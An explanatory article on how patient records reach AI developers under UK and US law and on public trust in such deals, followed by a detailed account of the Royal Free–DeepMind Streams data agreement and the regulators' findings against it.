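# Health data partnership scandals and public trust in AI developers

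## How patient records reach AI companies

In a health data partnership, a health body, such as a hospital or a national health service, gives a company access to patient records or lets the company process them. Since 2015 some of these companies have been AI developers, from laboratories such as Google DeepMind to small firms that sell AI-based software to hospitals. Several partnerships have become public scandals, starting with the agreement between the Royal Free hospital in London and DeepMind. More recently, patients have begun to give records directly to AI developers.

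Developers want medical records because they contain the diagnoses that AI systems need for training. *Artificial Intelligence*, guidance for patients and staff from NHS England, which runs the health service in England, gives the example of a system learning to recognise skin cancer, which needs many pictures of moles, each labelled as cancerous or not. Synthetic data, artificial records that resemble real ones, can replace some of this material early in training, but NHS England describes its use in the health service as still in its infancy.

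NHS England classes the use of patient records to train AI tools as a purpose beyond individual care, because the benefit goes to other people in the future. Training therefore requires different permissions from a clinician's use of an AI tool to read a patient's scan, which serves that patient's care.

### Confidence, consent and direct care

In the UK, both the duty of confidence and the newer data protection law apply to identifiable medical records. Under the duty of confidence, which judges developed case by case, a clinician may not disclose what a patient has said in confidence unless the patient consents or some other lawful reason exists. Data protection law, mainly the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), covers any use of information about an identifiable living person. According to NHS England's *Consent to using and sharing patient information*, a health body usually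 needs consent to satisfy the duty of confidence but not to satisfy data protection law, which accepts other grounds. A project that complies with one of these laws can therefore still breach the other.

Staff may infer a patient's consent when they share relevant information for direct care, which means preventing, investigating or treating illness in an identified person. NHS England's *Federated Data Platform*, the rulebook for a national data system, also requires the professionals involved to have a "legitimate relationship" with the patient. The National Data Guardian (NDG), an independent official who advises the health system in England on patient data, gives the example of a GP referring a patient to a hospital. Patients do not expect the hospital clinician to ask permission before opening the record, so their consent is implied.

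Staff may infer a patient's consent only to sharing that the patient would reasonably expect, and organisations have tried to go further. Professor Severs described these attempts at a 2017 seminar reported in the National Data Guardian (NDG)'s *Supporting health and care professionals to share data* (2017). In 2015 and 2016, the NDG and her advisory panel had considered several cases in which organisations wanted to use implied consent to justify new kinds of sharing between institutions. The panel responded by reaffirming existing tests for when staff may infer consent.

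A health body normally needs a patient's explicit consent, meaning a clear and specific statement, to use their records for anything other than direct care. Asking everyone whose record might train an AI system is likely to be impractical, as NHS England accepts in its *Artificial intelligence guidance for IG professionals*, last edited in May 2026 ("IG" is information governance). In that case, the project applies for support under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006. The Confidentiality Advisory Group, at the Health Research Authority, considers whether the use is in the public interest and whether the project needs each item of information. Support lifts the duty of confidence temporarily, subject to review. A health body can also use records without consent when the law requires it, for example under a court order, or when there is an overriding public interest, which it must judge case by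 case.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforced data protection law until 30 September 2026, when the Information Commission replaced it. The responsible government department, DCMS, said in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) that the regulator's role and powers would stay the same. The NDG, by contrast, can advise and challenge but cannot investigate or enforce, so it relies heavily on health bodies to tell it accurately what they are doing.

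### The hospital's contractor

In the first of the four routes, a hospital hires a company to run software on its records. Data protection law distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data and carry most of the legal responsibility, from processors, which handle the data only on a controller's instructions. On the Federated Data Platform, for instance, NHS England is the controller of the national system and the American software company Palantir is a processor.

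The ICO's *A guide to controllers and processors* states that an organisation that determines the purposes and means of processing is a controller, however a contract describes it. Under the guide's checklist, a processor has no interest in the end result and no say over what the data are used for. Commercial gain from the processing, apart from payment for a service, points towards being a controller. By these criteria, a firm that uses hospital records to improve a product it sells elsewhere looks less like a processor.

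The hospital makes this decision and must also inform patients. Before introducing an AI system, it must complete a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which sets out what data the system will use, who can see the data, what the risks are and how the hospital will control them. NHS England expects hospitals to tell patients through a notice on a website or in a waiting area, and more directly where a treatment involves AI. Hospitals do not ask each patient for permission if the software supports direct care. Patients can object, but that right is of little use to those who have never seen the notice.

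In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) governs the sharing of patient records. Its Privacy Rule binds health plans, certain care providers and the clearinghouses that handle health data for them. Plans and providers may use contractors, which the rule calls business associates. According to *Business Associates* (2002), from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the provider must obtain satisfactory assurances that the contractor will use the information only for the job it was engaged to do. These assurances must be in a written contract, and the contractor is also directly liable under parts of the rules, as HHS's *Covered Entities and Business Associates* explains. Signing a contract does not make a company a business associate if it is not doing such a job for the plan or provider. In that case, Boston University's *Administrative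 Requirements* instructs staff that the patient must authorise the sharing in writing or the Privacy Rule must permit it on another ground.

### The de-identified copy

Under the second route, the company receives a copy of the records without names and other direct identifiers. UK practice divides such records into pseudonymised and anonymised data. Pseudonymised data can be linked to a person only with further information, which the holder keeps separately, and the law still treats them as personal data. Data are anonymised if the recipient cannot identify anyone by any means it is reasonably likely to use. Only anonymised data can be used without a legal basis.

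The line between anonymous and identifiable data is hard to draw. NHS England gives the example of a very young patient with a rare disease in a named local area, whom a reader might recognise from the news even if the file contains no name. The health body must also consider what other data the recipient holds, since combining datasets can re-identify patients. This matters more when the recipient is a large technology company. The same principle applies to NHS England itself under the UK government's *NHS England's protection of patient data*, which treats de-identified information as confidential if an organisation also holds other data that could reverse the de-identification.

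American law is more mechanical. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* offers two methods, which the law firm Foley & Lardner summarizes in *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI*. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert uses statistical or scientific principles to determine that the risk of identification is very small. Under Safe Harbor, the provider removes eighteen listed identifiers and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the person, alone or in combination with other information. After either method, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts what anyone does with the de-identified copy.

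De-identified records appeal to AI developers because, according to the American Bar Association's *Privacy Concerns at the Intersection of Generative AI and Healthcare* (2023), a firm can train models on them without the patient's authorisation. A contractor that wants to de-identify a hospital's records for this purpose needs a clause in its agreement expressly allowing it. The hospital and the company therefore make the decision between themselves, and the Privacy Rule gives the patient no right to refuse.

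### Access without a copy

A secure data environment is a controlled computer system in which researchers approved by the body that runs it analyse records without taking them away. Keeping the data there does not remove the duty of confidence. The UK government's *Approval standards and guidelines* for the use of official health data require applicants whose work includes items such as names, dates of birth or NHS numbers to show how the project sets this duty aside. Training an AI system is not direct care, so in England it generally requires explicit consent or section 251 support, unless the records are anonymous.

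Patients learn of such work mainly through public notices, as they do with contractors, and can register a national data opt-out from some uses. But the health body keeps more control over the data once access begins. NHS England's suggested measures for AI projects include audit logs and limits on downloading or exporting data, which can be built into a secure data environment. A company with its own copy is bound mostly by its contract, and the hospital may struggle to check whether the company complies. The developer may still leave the environment with a trained model, and whether that model could reveal anything about the people in the records is a separate question.

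### Records that patients upload

In the last route, the patient decides to share the records. The 21st Century Cures Act has made this easier in the United States by penalising those who block people from health information they are entitled to. Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence* describes the result as a power to move records between systems and between "protection frameworks". In January 2026, critics were raising concerns about one destination, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, which connects medical records to the company's chatbot.

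HIPAA does not protect medical records once they reach ChatGPT Health. Organizations that are not covered providers, health plans or business associates do not have to comply with the law, and JD Supra's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI* places OpenAI outside these groups for this product. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues in EPIC's *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data* (2026) that OpenAI is bound only by its own disclosures and promises, and can change its terms whenever it likes.

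US federal rules on notifying people of health data breaches may still apply to consumer AI products, as may state laws such as Washington's My Health My Data Act, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Launch Health Focused Version of Consumer LLMs*, by the health law firm Hooper Lundy. But breach notification rules do little to limit uses that a company's own terms allow, and patients in states without such laws have few other protections. UK data protection law has no equivalent gap, because any organisation that decides why and how personal data is processed counts as a controller, whether or not it provides health care.

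### Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

A partnership can have every permission it needs and still lose public support. The differences between three terms that people often use interchangeably help explain why. Trust is people's willingness to rely on an organization, and trustworthiness is whether the organization deserves that trust. Legitimacy is public acceptance that an organization has the right to hold its data or power.

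The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for years that public debate focuses too much on trust and neglects trustworthiness. In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she said that "more trust is not an intelligent aim in this life". Bernard Madoff's victims, for example, trusted a fraudster with their savings. The sensible aim is to trust people according to whether they deserve it.

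Polls are a poor guide to who deserves trust. O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* cited a survey in which 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Such figures record attitudes to whole professions, and those attitudes need not follow the evidence. Someone deciding whether to rely on a particular promise needs evidence of the promiser's honesty, competence and reliability, in a form that a non-expert can use. O'Neill gives the example of a consent form that protects the doctor from liability but that the patient cannot understand. A long impact assessment on a hospital website may have much the same defect.

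Behaviour is better evidence of trust than survey answers, but only where people have a choice, as O'Neill (2002) argued in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*. People who really mistrust tap water can buy bottled water. Patients who need a hospital can hardly avoid having a hospital record, so keeping an appointment doesn't show that they trust the hospital's software supplier. In a 2009 lecture, O'Neill called the empirical study of trust "largely a distraction", which goes too far for health data. A health service that lets patients withdraw their records from research depends on their attitudes, whether or not those attitudes are well founded. Misplaced mistrust also does damage, as O'Neill's own example of parents refusing the MMR vaccine shows.

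*The social licence for research* (Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods, 2015) examines the legitimacy of care.data, a scheme that failed even though Parliament had given it a legal basis. Care.data was to extract records from GP practices in England every month for planning, research and other purposes, unless patients opted out. Within weeks of the start of a public information campaign, opposition had grown so strong that the scheme was suspended in February 2014. The paper looks closely at the leaflet meant to inform the public. It was addressed to households, so it could be mistaken for junk mail, and it contained no opt-out form. It also left out a small risk of re-identification that the body collecting the data had acknowledged.

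Carter and colleagues base their explanation on the idea of a "social licence", which they borrow from writing on corporate responsibility. The stock example there is Australian mining, where a company can obey every regulation and still face obstruction and delay if it falls short of what society expects. For research on medical records, they write that "legal authority does not necessarily command social legitimacy" and propose that the licence depends on reciprocity, not exploiting people, and serving the public good. They argue that care.data also unsettled the confidential relationship between patient and GP, and that its stated aims included driving economic growth, which many patients would not recognise as a reason for giving up their records.

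The argument is persuasive about care.data, but it explains a failure after the event and does not measure anyone's trust. It is much easier to see that a project lacks a social licence once protests have started than beforehand. Guidance from the University of Edinburgh (2021) also warns that project leaders have to keep showing that they are trustworthy and may lose the licence if they stop.

These distinctions come down to four questions about any partnership: what the hospital and the company told people, what was true, who revealed any fault, and what changed afterwards. A gap between what they said and what was true counts against their honesty, however good the software. O'Neill observes that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness, so a fault that a company reports itself is different evidence from one that a journalist uncovers. Afterwards there may be a new contract,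 a new law, deletion of the data, or no change at all.

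## What the Royal Free hospital agreed with DeepMind

The first partnership to become a scandal began in July 2015, when clinicians at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs three hospitals in north London, approached DeepMind about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, had never supplied software to a hospital. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), which the company appointed to scrutinise its health work, confirmed that the clinicians made the first approach.

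The trust had good reason to want help with acute kidney injury. Royal Free London's *NHS and technology leaders agree groundbreaking partnership* (2016) reports that the condition may be associated with nearly 40,000 extra deaths a year in England, and that treating it costs the NHS there more than £1 billion. The trust's medical director, Stephen Powis, said that earlier treatment could prevent a quarter of the deaths, or roughly 10,000 a year. The trust's later *Statement re DeepMind data processing agreement during testing phase Streams app* refers to up to 40,000 people dying preventably from "conditions like acute kidney injury", which is hard to reconcile with its earlier figures.

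### How Streams worked

Doctors diagnose kidney injury mainly from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. In June 2014 NHS England issued a safety alert calling on hospitals to adopt a standard algorithm written by kidney specialists and biochemists. It compares a patient's latest creatinine result with earlier ones and flags a worrying rise. Hugh Montgomery, a professor who advised DeepMind, said on BBC radio in May 2016 that the algorithm produced a flag in a laboratory system, but someone still had to look for it, recognise what it meant and decide what to do.

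The hospital's systems sent blood results over an encrypted link to servers that ran the NHS algorithm. If the algorithm found a significant change, DeepMind's app, Streams, sent an alert to a specialist's phone within seconds, along with relevant parts of the patient's history, such as earlier blood tests or a past kidney transplant. Powis explained in Royal Free Hospital's *Request for information* (2016), a letter to the National Data Guardian, that the prototype generated alerts only for in-patients and emergency patients at the Royal Free Hospital itself. But it also needed blood results from outpatient clinics and GPs to work out what was normal for each patient.

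Streams did not use machine learning. Its algorithm was a fixed rule, and the rest of the app moved and displayed information. This raised the question of why the hospital needed an AI laboratory to build it. In 2018 DeepMind's lawyers wrote that they did not think the ideas behind Streams "particularly ground-breaking", a remark that medConfidential, a British campaign group on medical privacy, has republished.

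The Streams app seems to have been useful. The clinical team accepted in *Service evaluation of the implementation of a digitally-enabled care pathway* (2017) that it was uncertain whether alerts alone improve care, so the hospital built a new way of responding to them around the app. Clinicians began using Streams in early 2017, and within weeks nurses reported saving up to two hours a day, according to Royal Free London's *New app helping improve patient care*. A peer-reviewed evaluation later found that the average cost of admitting a patient with kidney injury had fallen by 17%, or £2,123, as reported in Digital Health's *DeepMind's Streams app saves £2,000 per patient, peer review finds* (2019). The controversy was about the records DeepMind received more than a year before any patient's care depended on the app.

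### The eight-page agreement

On 29 September 2015 the trust and Google UK Limited signed an eight-page, two-year information sharing agreement. (*UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, a post on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, gives the date as 30 September.) Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, signed for the company, and the trust's head of information governance signed for the hospital.

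Powles and Hodson's *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017) is the fullest study of the deal. Julia Powles was a legal researcher at Cambridge, and Hal Hodson was the journalist who had broken the story in *New Scientist*, so neither was a neutral observer. Their central finding is that the agreement covered more than kidney-injury alerts. It also let DeepMind build tools for analytics, detection, diagnosis and decision support "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". The records were also to help create Patient Rescue, a service intended for NHS hospital trusts in general, which the agreement described as "a proof of concept technology platform that enables analytics as a service". Powles and Hodson concluded that this wording would have let DeepMind build a system aimed at any illness or any part of the body.

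The agreement contained limits, though accounts of them differ. It named the hospital as data controller and DeepMind as processor, and required the company to act on the hospital's instructions. According to ITPro's *Google's DeepMind can read 1.6 million NHS patients' records*, it also barred Google from using the records elsewhere in its business and required the company to return or destroy them after September 2017. Powles and Hodson read the same document and found nothing in it about keeping the records separate from Google's other data, and nothing restricting the use of AI.

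DeepMind's staff answered the study in 2017, and their reply tends to support the study's criticism about links to Google's other data. They cited clauses that kept the data inside the European Economic Area and allowed access only to staff appointed by DeepMind and Google UK, but they cited no clause against linking the records to Google accounts. They argued that such linking would have breached the general duty to follow the hospital's instructions, and that a general duty protects a hospital better than a list of prohibitions. That is a respectable way to draft a contract, but it depends on the hospital giving instructions.

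On AI, the hospital told the National Data Guardian that the contract ruled out research and other secondary uses. Those limits would not obviously stop a company from putting a machine-learning tool into a product for direct care, and such a tool could fairly be described as "diagnosis and decision support".

### The records that moved

The first records left the hospital on 18 November 2015 for a London data centre where DeepMind rented space. They included names and NHS numbers, and covered every admission, discharge and transfer at the trust's hospitals going back more than five years, along with blood test results, critical care and accident and emergency records, and diagnosis and procedure codes. After a meeting in May 2016, Fiona Caldicott, then National Data Guardian, wrote to Powis to check that she had understood the project (Caldicott (2016), *Your attendance at the National Data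 Guardian's Panel*). She also listed imaging data among what DeepMind held, and believed that outpatient and GP data might follow. Powis replied that the prototype was already using blood results from both.

The number of patients is usually given as 1.6 million. The ICO's investigation put the total at about 1.6 million partial records, from people treated over the previous five years. Powles and Hodson wrote in 2017 that no outsider knew the exact number, and traced the 1.6 million figure to an NHS web page that gave it as the number of patients the trust saw in a single year. If the figure is annual, the five-year total could be higher. The ICO's count is the better guide because the regulator had examined the project itself.

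The hospital and DeepMind also gave different reasons for sharing old records. Their agreement provided the company with five years of history "to aid service evaluation and audit of the new product", but in public they said that doctors receiving an alert needed to see the patient's past. Both reasons might be sound, but only the second requires everyone's records, because a sample is enough to check how well an app performs.

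Few people checked the arrangement before the transfer. The trust began its privacy impact assessment, an earlier form of the DPIA, on 8 October 2015, nine days after signing. Powles and Hodson found that it did not consider the five years of historical records or the patients who would never have the relevant blood test. The trust's press office told Hodson that there was no record of the trust's Caldicott Guardian, the senior person responsible for patient confidentiality, reviewing the deal until months after the signing. The parties did not ask the ICO for advice or apply to the Confidentiality Advisory Group for section 251 support.

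DeepMind completed the NHS's information governance toolkit, a self-assessment of data security. Suleyman told the *Guardian* that the company had scored 100% and that hardly anyone else had done so. NHS officials later audited the submission and the data centre, and nobody has shown that the records were badly protected. But the toolkit only assesses whether a company can keep records safe, not whether it should have them.

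The trust did not tell patients about the deal with DeepMind. It said on its website only that it shared information with other organisations, some outside the NHS, to provide care. The hospital was relying on implied consent, but it is difficult to see how patients could reasonably have expected this sharing. When critics objected, DeepMind's staff answered that hospitals do not need consent for routine clinical software and could not practically obtain it. Powles and Hodson had already described a counter-example in Connecting Care, a shared-records scheme around Bristol, which in 2015 sent a mass mailing to people in the area explaining who would receive their data and how to opt out.

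### The memorandum and the research plans

On 28 January 2016, while the first tests of Streams were under way, the Royal Free and DeepMind signed a memorandum of understanding for a much larger collaboration, a "broad ranging, mutually beneficial partnership". The memorandum was not legally binding. The two sides planned to meet quarterly to choose projects, each of which would have its own agreement. Possible projects included predicting in real time which patients would deteriorate, die or return to hospital, managing beds and junior doctors, and reading traces of babies' heartbeats during labour.

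The memorandum openly set out what each side wanted. The hospital hoped for "reputational gain" from an alliance with a partner of the highest profile, and a place at the forefront of a promising technology. DeepMind wanted a clinical test-bed, guidance on developing products and data for machine-learning research, which Powles and Hodson saw as its main aim.

*Response to DeepMind* (Powles and Hodson, 2018) points out that the company applied in October 2015, before any records moved, for ethical approval to use machine learning to improve the prediction of kidney injury. DeepMind said the NHS algorithm could miss cases, misjudge their severity and flag people who were not ill. A research ethics committee approved the application in November. medConfidential (2017) quoted a line from the application in which DeepMind claimed to have the trust's "full approval" for research on anonymised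 records, provided that the ethics committee agreed. The company later told journalists that any research would first need a separate collaboration agreement with the hospital.

Those two statements are compatible, since a hospital can approve a plan in principle and still require a contract. The application also doesn't show that any research took place. Powis told Caldicott in July 2016 that the research had not started, still needed further approvals and would use only anonymised or pseudonymised data. The trust has since denied that any AI research took place. Powles and Hodson never claimed that DeepMind had trained a model on the records, and medConfidential was still asking in October 2017 whether it had, complaining that the company qualified its answers. But the application does undermine the impression that AI had no place in the project. The hospital's board minutes from February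 2016 also describe a partnership to develop "artificial intelligence healthcare products".

### What the public learned, and when

DeepMind and the Royal Free announced their work on 24 February 2016. In its launch post, DeepMind wrote about supporting nurses and doctors, named kidney injury as an early project alongside Hark, an app for hospital staff, and promised to build its technology "while absolutely protecting the confidentiality of patient data". It did not mention five years of records. Suleyman told the *Guardian* that the pilot app used no AI, though this might change, and that he hoped to work on alerts for other dangerous conditions such as sepsis.

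On 29 April *New Scientist* published the information sharing agreement, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The trust first stated that DeepMind would receive no identifiable data, then had to correct itself, as KirCCS, a cyber security research centre at the University of Kent, noted at the time. Coverage then turned to research, with a BBC headline describing Google as gaining access to records "for research" and reporters asking where the research approvals were. On 4 May, after the *Daily Mail* had put the story on its front page, Montgomery told BBC radio that the project was direct care.

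According to medConfidential (2016), which compiled a timeline that month, this was the first time anyone had said so in public. A trust spokesman then told the news site TechCrunch that the agreement did not enable DeepMind to apply AI to the data. The public learned the legal basis of the transfer more than five months after it began, in answer to press questions. The trust also began to publicise an opt-out, which few patients could have used earlier because they did not know about the transfer.

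The memorandum came out in June through another freedom of information request. Together, the documents show how far the public account lagged behind the private one.

| Document | Date | Public from | Uses it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing agreement | 29 September 2015 | 29 April 2016 | Kidney-injury alerts; diagnosis and decision support for many conditions; Patient Rescue |
| Memorandum of understanding (not binding) | 28 January 2016 | June 2016 | Prediction of deterioration, death and readmission; bed and staff management; reading of heart traces in labour |
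| Launch announcement | 24 February 2016 | Same day | Early work on kidney injury and Hark |
| Replacement agreements | 10 November 2016 | November 2016 | Kidney-injury alerts, then sepsis and organ failure; management of clinical tasks |

DeepMind's staff later objected that there had been no gap between the contract and the company's public statements, because Suleyman had spoken of sepsis at the launch and the company had always been open about its wider ambitions. This is partly fair, since anyone who read the *Guardian* in February 2016 knew that the company wanted to go beyond kidneys. Powles and Hodson replied that "purpose" has a specific meaning in data protection law, and that a hope for future products is not a purpose for holding today's records. Whenever anyone asked why DeepMind had these particular records, the answer was kidney injury. Powles and Hodson have the stronger argument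 on this point, because the broad purposes were in a signed contract that patients could not see, and the press statements available to them gave the narrow one.

In November 2016 the trust and DeepMind replaced the agreement, ten months before it would have expired. The new five-year deal consisted of a services agreement and a separate data processing agreement, both of which they published. It expressly restricted combining the records with other data and set up a process for overseeing their use. DeepMind also promised a system for logging who had looked at each record and why. These changes addressed criticism of the old agreement's wording but not of its scale. By the trust's own account, the types of data were similar and the number of patients stayed the same. Phil Booth of medConfidential complained in Digital Health's *Google DeepMind and Royal Free in five-year deal* that Google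 would still get data on everyone who had attended in the previous five years.

### Did the hospital need to send every record?

The trust said that kidney injury affects about one in six in-patients. If that rate held across the 1.6 million records, about 267,000 would belong to patients with kidney injury and about 1.33 million to people without it. Powles and Hodson argued from this figure that as many as five-sixths of the patients were not in a direct care relationship with DeepMind, so implied consent could not cover them.

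These numbers are only illustrative. The one-in-six rate applies to in-patients, but the dataset also covered people who had visited accident and emergency and gone home, among whom the condition is presumably rarer, so the 267,000 could be too high. It could also be too low, because someone admitted four times in five years has four chances of developing the condition. The trust elsewhere gave a rate of up to one in five for emergency admissions, which would raise the figure to 320,000. More importantly, Streams had to check many more people than it flagged. Kidney function is among the most common routine blood tests, and everyone who has one is being monitored in some sense, whatever the result. Powles and Hodson acknowledged that the fraction was very uncertain and that monitoring counted.

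The argument is stronger when it is limited to a smaller group of patients. medConfidential asked what direct care purpose there could be in releasing the records of someone who visited accident and emergency, had no blood test and would never return. Powles and Hodson added patients who had since died. No plausible rate of kidney injury would justify transferring those records. Such records existed whichever estimate is right, although their number depends on it.

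The hospital and the company had a serious argument for sharing more data than the NHS algorithm uses. Powis told Caldicott that the algorithm needs only one year of creatinine results, but a doctor treating the patient needs more. Someone who has had four kidney injuries in three years, a transplant, or kidney stones needs different treatment. A hospital also cannot tell in advance which patients will need treatment. Kun (2018), in *Editorial DeepMind*, printed in full a complaint by six of DeepMind's staff and advisers, most of them doctors, which gave the example of a fit 25-year-old who develops kidney injury after appendicitis. They also corrected the original study's use of broken bones as an example of irrelevant history, since about a quarter of elderly patients with a hip fracture develop a kidney injury.

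Their main argument was that Streams, like every patient record system, held the records of people who were well in case they fell ill. A GP surgery that uses a company's software does not delete patients who have no appointment. They also pointed out, correctly, that direct care is a relationship between a patient and a clinician, and that a data processor can rely on the hospital's relationship without having its own. So the five-sixths argument was aimed at the wrong party, because DeepMind did not need to be caring for these patients if the hospital was.

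Even with that correction, the hospital still had to show that sending a given record to DeepMind served somebody's care. Powles and Hodson replied that an alert app for one condition is not a general record system, and that the GP comparison sets no limit. If a company may hold a record because the patient might one day need the app, it may hold the record of everyone in the NHS. They suggested instead that the hospital send a patient's history only once that patient had a blood test. DeepMind's staff answered that this would not be "a clinically safe proposition" and that the hospital's kidney consultants had asked for five years of everyone's data, but they did not explain why the narrower design would be unsafe. Powis came closer to a reason when he told Caldicott that building Streams on the hospital's existing computer systems would have been impossible. That may well have been true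 in 2015, when many hospital systems could not supply a single patient's data in real time, but the reason would hold only until the hospital's IT improved.

The defence is weakest on timing. Its argument that doctors need a full history applies to an app they are using to treat people, but in November 2015 no one was using Streams that way, and no one would until early 2017. Until then, the defence has to rest on testing. The trust argued that testing new systems on live data before relying on them was normal practice and a requirement of NHS safety standards, and that "no responsible hospital" would do otherwise. Testers needed to compare what Streams displayed with what the hospital's existing systems held. Caldicott herself accepted that such testing matters.

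There were three small tests, in December 2015, February 2016 and May 2016. Each lasted a few days, and according to the trust no more than six clinicians used the app in any of them. Such tests require some real records, and perhaps the full histories of patients on a few wards. The trust's explanation does not show that they required the records of every patient from the previous five years, including the dead. Developing the app does not justify using those records either, because DeepMind's staff said they had developed it on simulated data, not real patients' records.

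In 2018, Powles and Hodson asked "what was the data transferred for?" if DeepMind did not use the records to build the software, used only a small sample to test it, and was not yet treating patients with it. Neither the hospital nor DeepMind has given a convincing answer. The ICO had already ruled in July 2017 that the trust had no legal basis for using the records in testing, as DeepMind (2017) acknowledged.

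### The rest of the exchange

The complaint reached the journal *Health and Technology* in May 2017, two months after the study appeared. It alleged 37 factual inaccuracies and unsupported statements, and ten breaches of the journal's guidelines, such as citing newspaper articles and personal letters. Luis Kun, the editor, rejected the claim that the study had breached the guidelines and published the whole complaint alongside the reply. Many of the 37 points were disagreements about law or interpretation presented as errors. Others relied on the November 2016 contract, which the study had expressly excluded.

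DeepMind's staff maintained that the company was only a processor, because the hospital alone had made the decisions that belong to a controller, such as which data to collect and why. Powles and Hodson had argued that DeepMind was probably a joint controller, because the purposes were so broad and the company had so much more technical knowledge than the hospital. Their best evidence came after publication, when Hodson used the Freedom of Information Act to ask for the instructions the trust had given to DeepMind, and the trust could supply only the original agreement. The trust may have given other instructions in meetings, as can happen in a small project. But DeepMind's whole answer on Google accounts and AI was that it could act only as instructed, and in August 2017 the hospital had no written instructions to show beyond that agreement.

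Powles and Hodson's study criticised DeepMind for testing Streams on live data without first registering it with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK. DeepMind's staff replied that the tests did not require registration, and the MHRA confirmed this in May 2017 in response to a freedom of information request. Powles and Hodson accepted the ruling but found it surprising. In emails released under the same request, a DeepMind clinician had argued that Streams was not a medical device. An MHRA official disagreed, and the company then registered it.

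## What the regulators and courts decided about the Royal Free deal

DeepMind registered Streams as a medical device on 30 August 2016, and the MHRA had no further part in the case. The NDG and the ICO, and later the courts, considered whether the hospital had been entitled to send the records at all. According to medConfidential's *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017), the campaign group complained to both offices in June 2016. The NDG's panel had already questioned the hospital and DeepMind in May.

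### The National Data Guardian's letters

The hospital relied on implied consent for direct care. Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, assessed that argument in *The Royal Free Hospital's sharing of data with Google DeepMind* (2016), a letter of 12 October to the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham. She wrote that no clinician was yet using Streams to treat patients. The hospital had told her only of small tests of a prototype, "with a focus on refining the design and functionality". She concluded that no direct care had taken place, so implied consent could not justify the transfer.

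Her panel also complained that the hospital had made too little effort to tell patients or let them object, and that DeepMind held blood results from GP surgeries. The published contract did not mention these results, and the GPs, not the hospital, were their data controllers. Caldicott planned to suggest that the trust consider taking the records back and suspend further updates. She first asked Denham whether this might prejudice the ICO's investigation, and acknowledged that her own office did not yet have a statutory basis.

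Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, wrote to Stephen Powis, the trust's medical director, on 16 December (the National Data Guardian's *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016)). By then the ICO had asked to lead on the case, and she addressed only the principle. She wrote that work to develop new technology "cannot be regarded as direct care", even if the finished product will provide it. Her panel also did not believe that the sharing had matched patients' reasonable expectations, which implied consent requires. She no longer suggested taking the records back. The trust had just replaced its contract with DeepMind, which kept the data, and Streams went into live use two months later.

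Under Caldicott's rule, hospitals can still test software on real records, but they need a different permission, which the Royal Free had not sought.

### Four breaches and no fine

On 3 July 2017 the ICO ruled that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998. *Prismall v Google UK* (Williams, 2023), the High Court's judgment on a later claim by patients, records that the ICO found breaches of the first, third, sixth and seventh of the Act's eight principles for handling personal data.

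The first principle required processing to be fair and lawful. The ICO considered the hospital's processing unfair because patients had not been adequately informed and would not have expected their data to be used this way. MDDUS's *Hospital breached data protection rules for Google app trial* quotes the regulator's example of someone who had been to accident and emergency in the previous five years and would not expect an outside company to have their data for testing an app, "however positive the aims of that application may be". The processing was also unlawful. The ICO did not accept that testing was direct care, so the hospital could not rely on implied consent to justify breaching its duty of confidence. A breach of confidence also breaches data protection law, which requires processing to be lawful in general.

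The third principle requires that data not be excessive. Denham wrote in the ICO's *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case* that her office had not "been persuaded that it was necessary and proportionate" to disclose 1.6 million records to test the app. She did not suggest an acceptable number, because it was for the hospital to justify the one it had chosen. Evidence that emerged six years later supports her. Cían Hughes, a doctor who had helped to build Streams and still worked for Google, told the High Court that the transfer covered up to four years of history, since much of the older data was unusable. In 2016–17 the hospital told DeepMind to delete all data from before about November 2014. It seems to have managed with much less than the five years of data that DeepMind said the hospital's kidney consultants had requested.

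The sixth principle protected patients' rights, including a right under section 10 of the Act to object to some uses of their data. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO was concerned that patients had too little information to exercise this right.

Nobody had found a leak, but the seventh principle, on security, also required a controller to bind its processor with an adequate written contract. The ICO found that the 2015 agreement did not do enough to ensure that DeepMind received the minimum of data and used it only for a limited purpose. The regulator therefore agreed with Powles and Hodson's main criticism of the contract.

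Denham also criticised the trust for completing its privacy impact assessment only after DeepMind had the data. According to Hughes's evidence, the bulk transfer took place and the live feed started in October 2015, the same month the trust began the assessment. The ICO's account is that DeepMind began processing the data some weeks later, in November.

The trust signed an undertaking to put matters right. According to the ICO's *Royal Free* (2017), it had to:

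- establish a proper legal basis for the DeepMind project and any future trials;
- explain how it would respect the duty of confidence in future trials;
- complete a privacy impact assessment that included steps to ensure transparency;
- commission an audit of the trial, which the ICO could publish.

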